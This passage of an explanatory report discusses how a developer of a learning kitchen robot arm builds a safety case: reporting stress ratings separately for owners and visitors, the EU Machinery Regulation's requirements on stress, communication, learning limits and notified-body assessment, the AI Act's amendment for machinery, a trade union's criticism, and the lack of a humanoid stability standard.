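Disagreement about feelings needs different treatment, because nobody is mistaken. If the arm alarms 2% of 90 owners and 40% of 10 visitors, the overall rate is 5.8%, which looks reassuring even though many visitors are alarmed. A developer should report the two groups separately and probably limit the claim that users are not alarmed to owners. The safety case would then need a separate claim for visitors, perhaps supported by a slower mode when the arm detects someone new.

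### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It may not cover the kitchen arm. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a manufacturer could argue that a plug-in arm for the home is such an appliance. The exclusion would not apply to the same arm built for restaurants.

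Where the regulation applies, manufacturers must address stress in their designs. They must minimise operators' psychological stress and adapt their protection against it to the way people and machines share a space, even if they don't work together directly. The regulation sets no numerical limit for stress and names no questionnaire, so manufacturers have to choose a measure and justify it.

The general duty on stress covers "operators", meaning people who install, run, clean, repair or otherwise handle the machine. The regulation has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone in the danger zone. A guest who walks past the arm is an exposed person but not an operator, so the operator's questionnaire answers can't be used to show that the guest is safe.

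If a machine's behaviour is meant to keep evolving, the manufacturer must, where relevant, make it respond to people appropriately and communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. Examples of such responses include words, gestures and facial expressions. These seem to be signals the machine gives, so a manufacturer probably doesn't have to fit a system that reads people's faces.

Communication is easier to test than stress because there is a right answer. The developer can pause the kitchen arm just before a handover, ask people what it will do next, and compare their answers with what it does.

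The regulation also limits what a robot may learn from its owner. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment and prevent later changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes during learning. If an impatient owner keeps praising fast handovers, the arm may speed up only within those limits.

Even one slip in 100,000 breaks the regulation's ban on dropping held objects. However, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the regulation requires the manufacturer to get as close as possible. The grip tests in the safety case would be part of the argument that the manufacturer has done so.

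### Outside assessment and the AI Act

Some learned systems need an independent check by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has approved for this work. The regulation's wording covers only systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and it isn't obvious whether that includes a policy that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

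A safety function is a function that helps carry out a protective measure. A learned system that stops the kitchen arm when a handover resembles earlier ones that people stopped is therefore a more likely candidate for outside assessment than the policy that moves the knife.

Official guidance may settle some of these questions. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the European Commission planned to publish its guide in the fourth quarter of 2026, and draft chapters dated 18 October were already available. The guide's legal force was uncertain. Draft minutes from the EU's expert group on machinery (MEG, 2026) record a discussion about whether it could impose binding requirements or only offer support.

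The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the part of the Act where those requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

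In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until the replacement rules apply, and that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Workers do lack that protection for now, but the change isn't the only cause, because the same regulation also postponed the AI Act's requirements for other high-risk products to August 2028. The greater danger is that the replacement rules will arrive late or be weaker.

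The confederation's example is a forklift whose AI brake fails and leaves no record of why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring that self-evolving machines allow safety-related decisions to be recorded and that the data be kept for a year. But the rule makes the data available only to authorities that make a reasoned request, so it would not give the driver a right to see them.

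The British bodies and the California rules described earlier also mainly require engineering evidence and records of events. Under these requirements, users' approval does not count as proof that a robot rarely causes harm.

### Waiting for a humanoid standard

Mounting the kitchen arm on a two-legged robot would add another claim to the safety case, that the robot won't fall on anyone. Some manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts its robots' battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low, according to Mint. ISO expects to publish its stability standard by mid-2028. Until then, a company that wants to sell a walking household robot will have to devise its own tests and justify them in its safety case.
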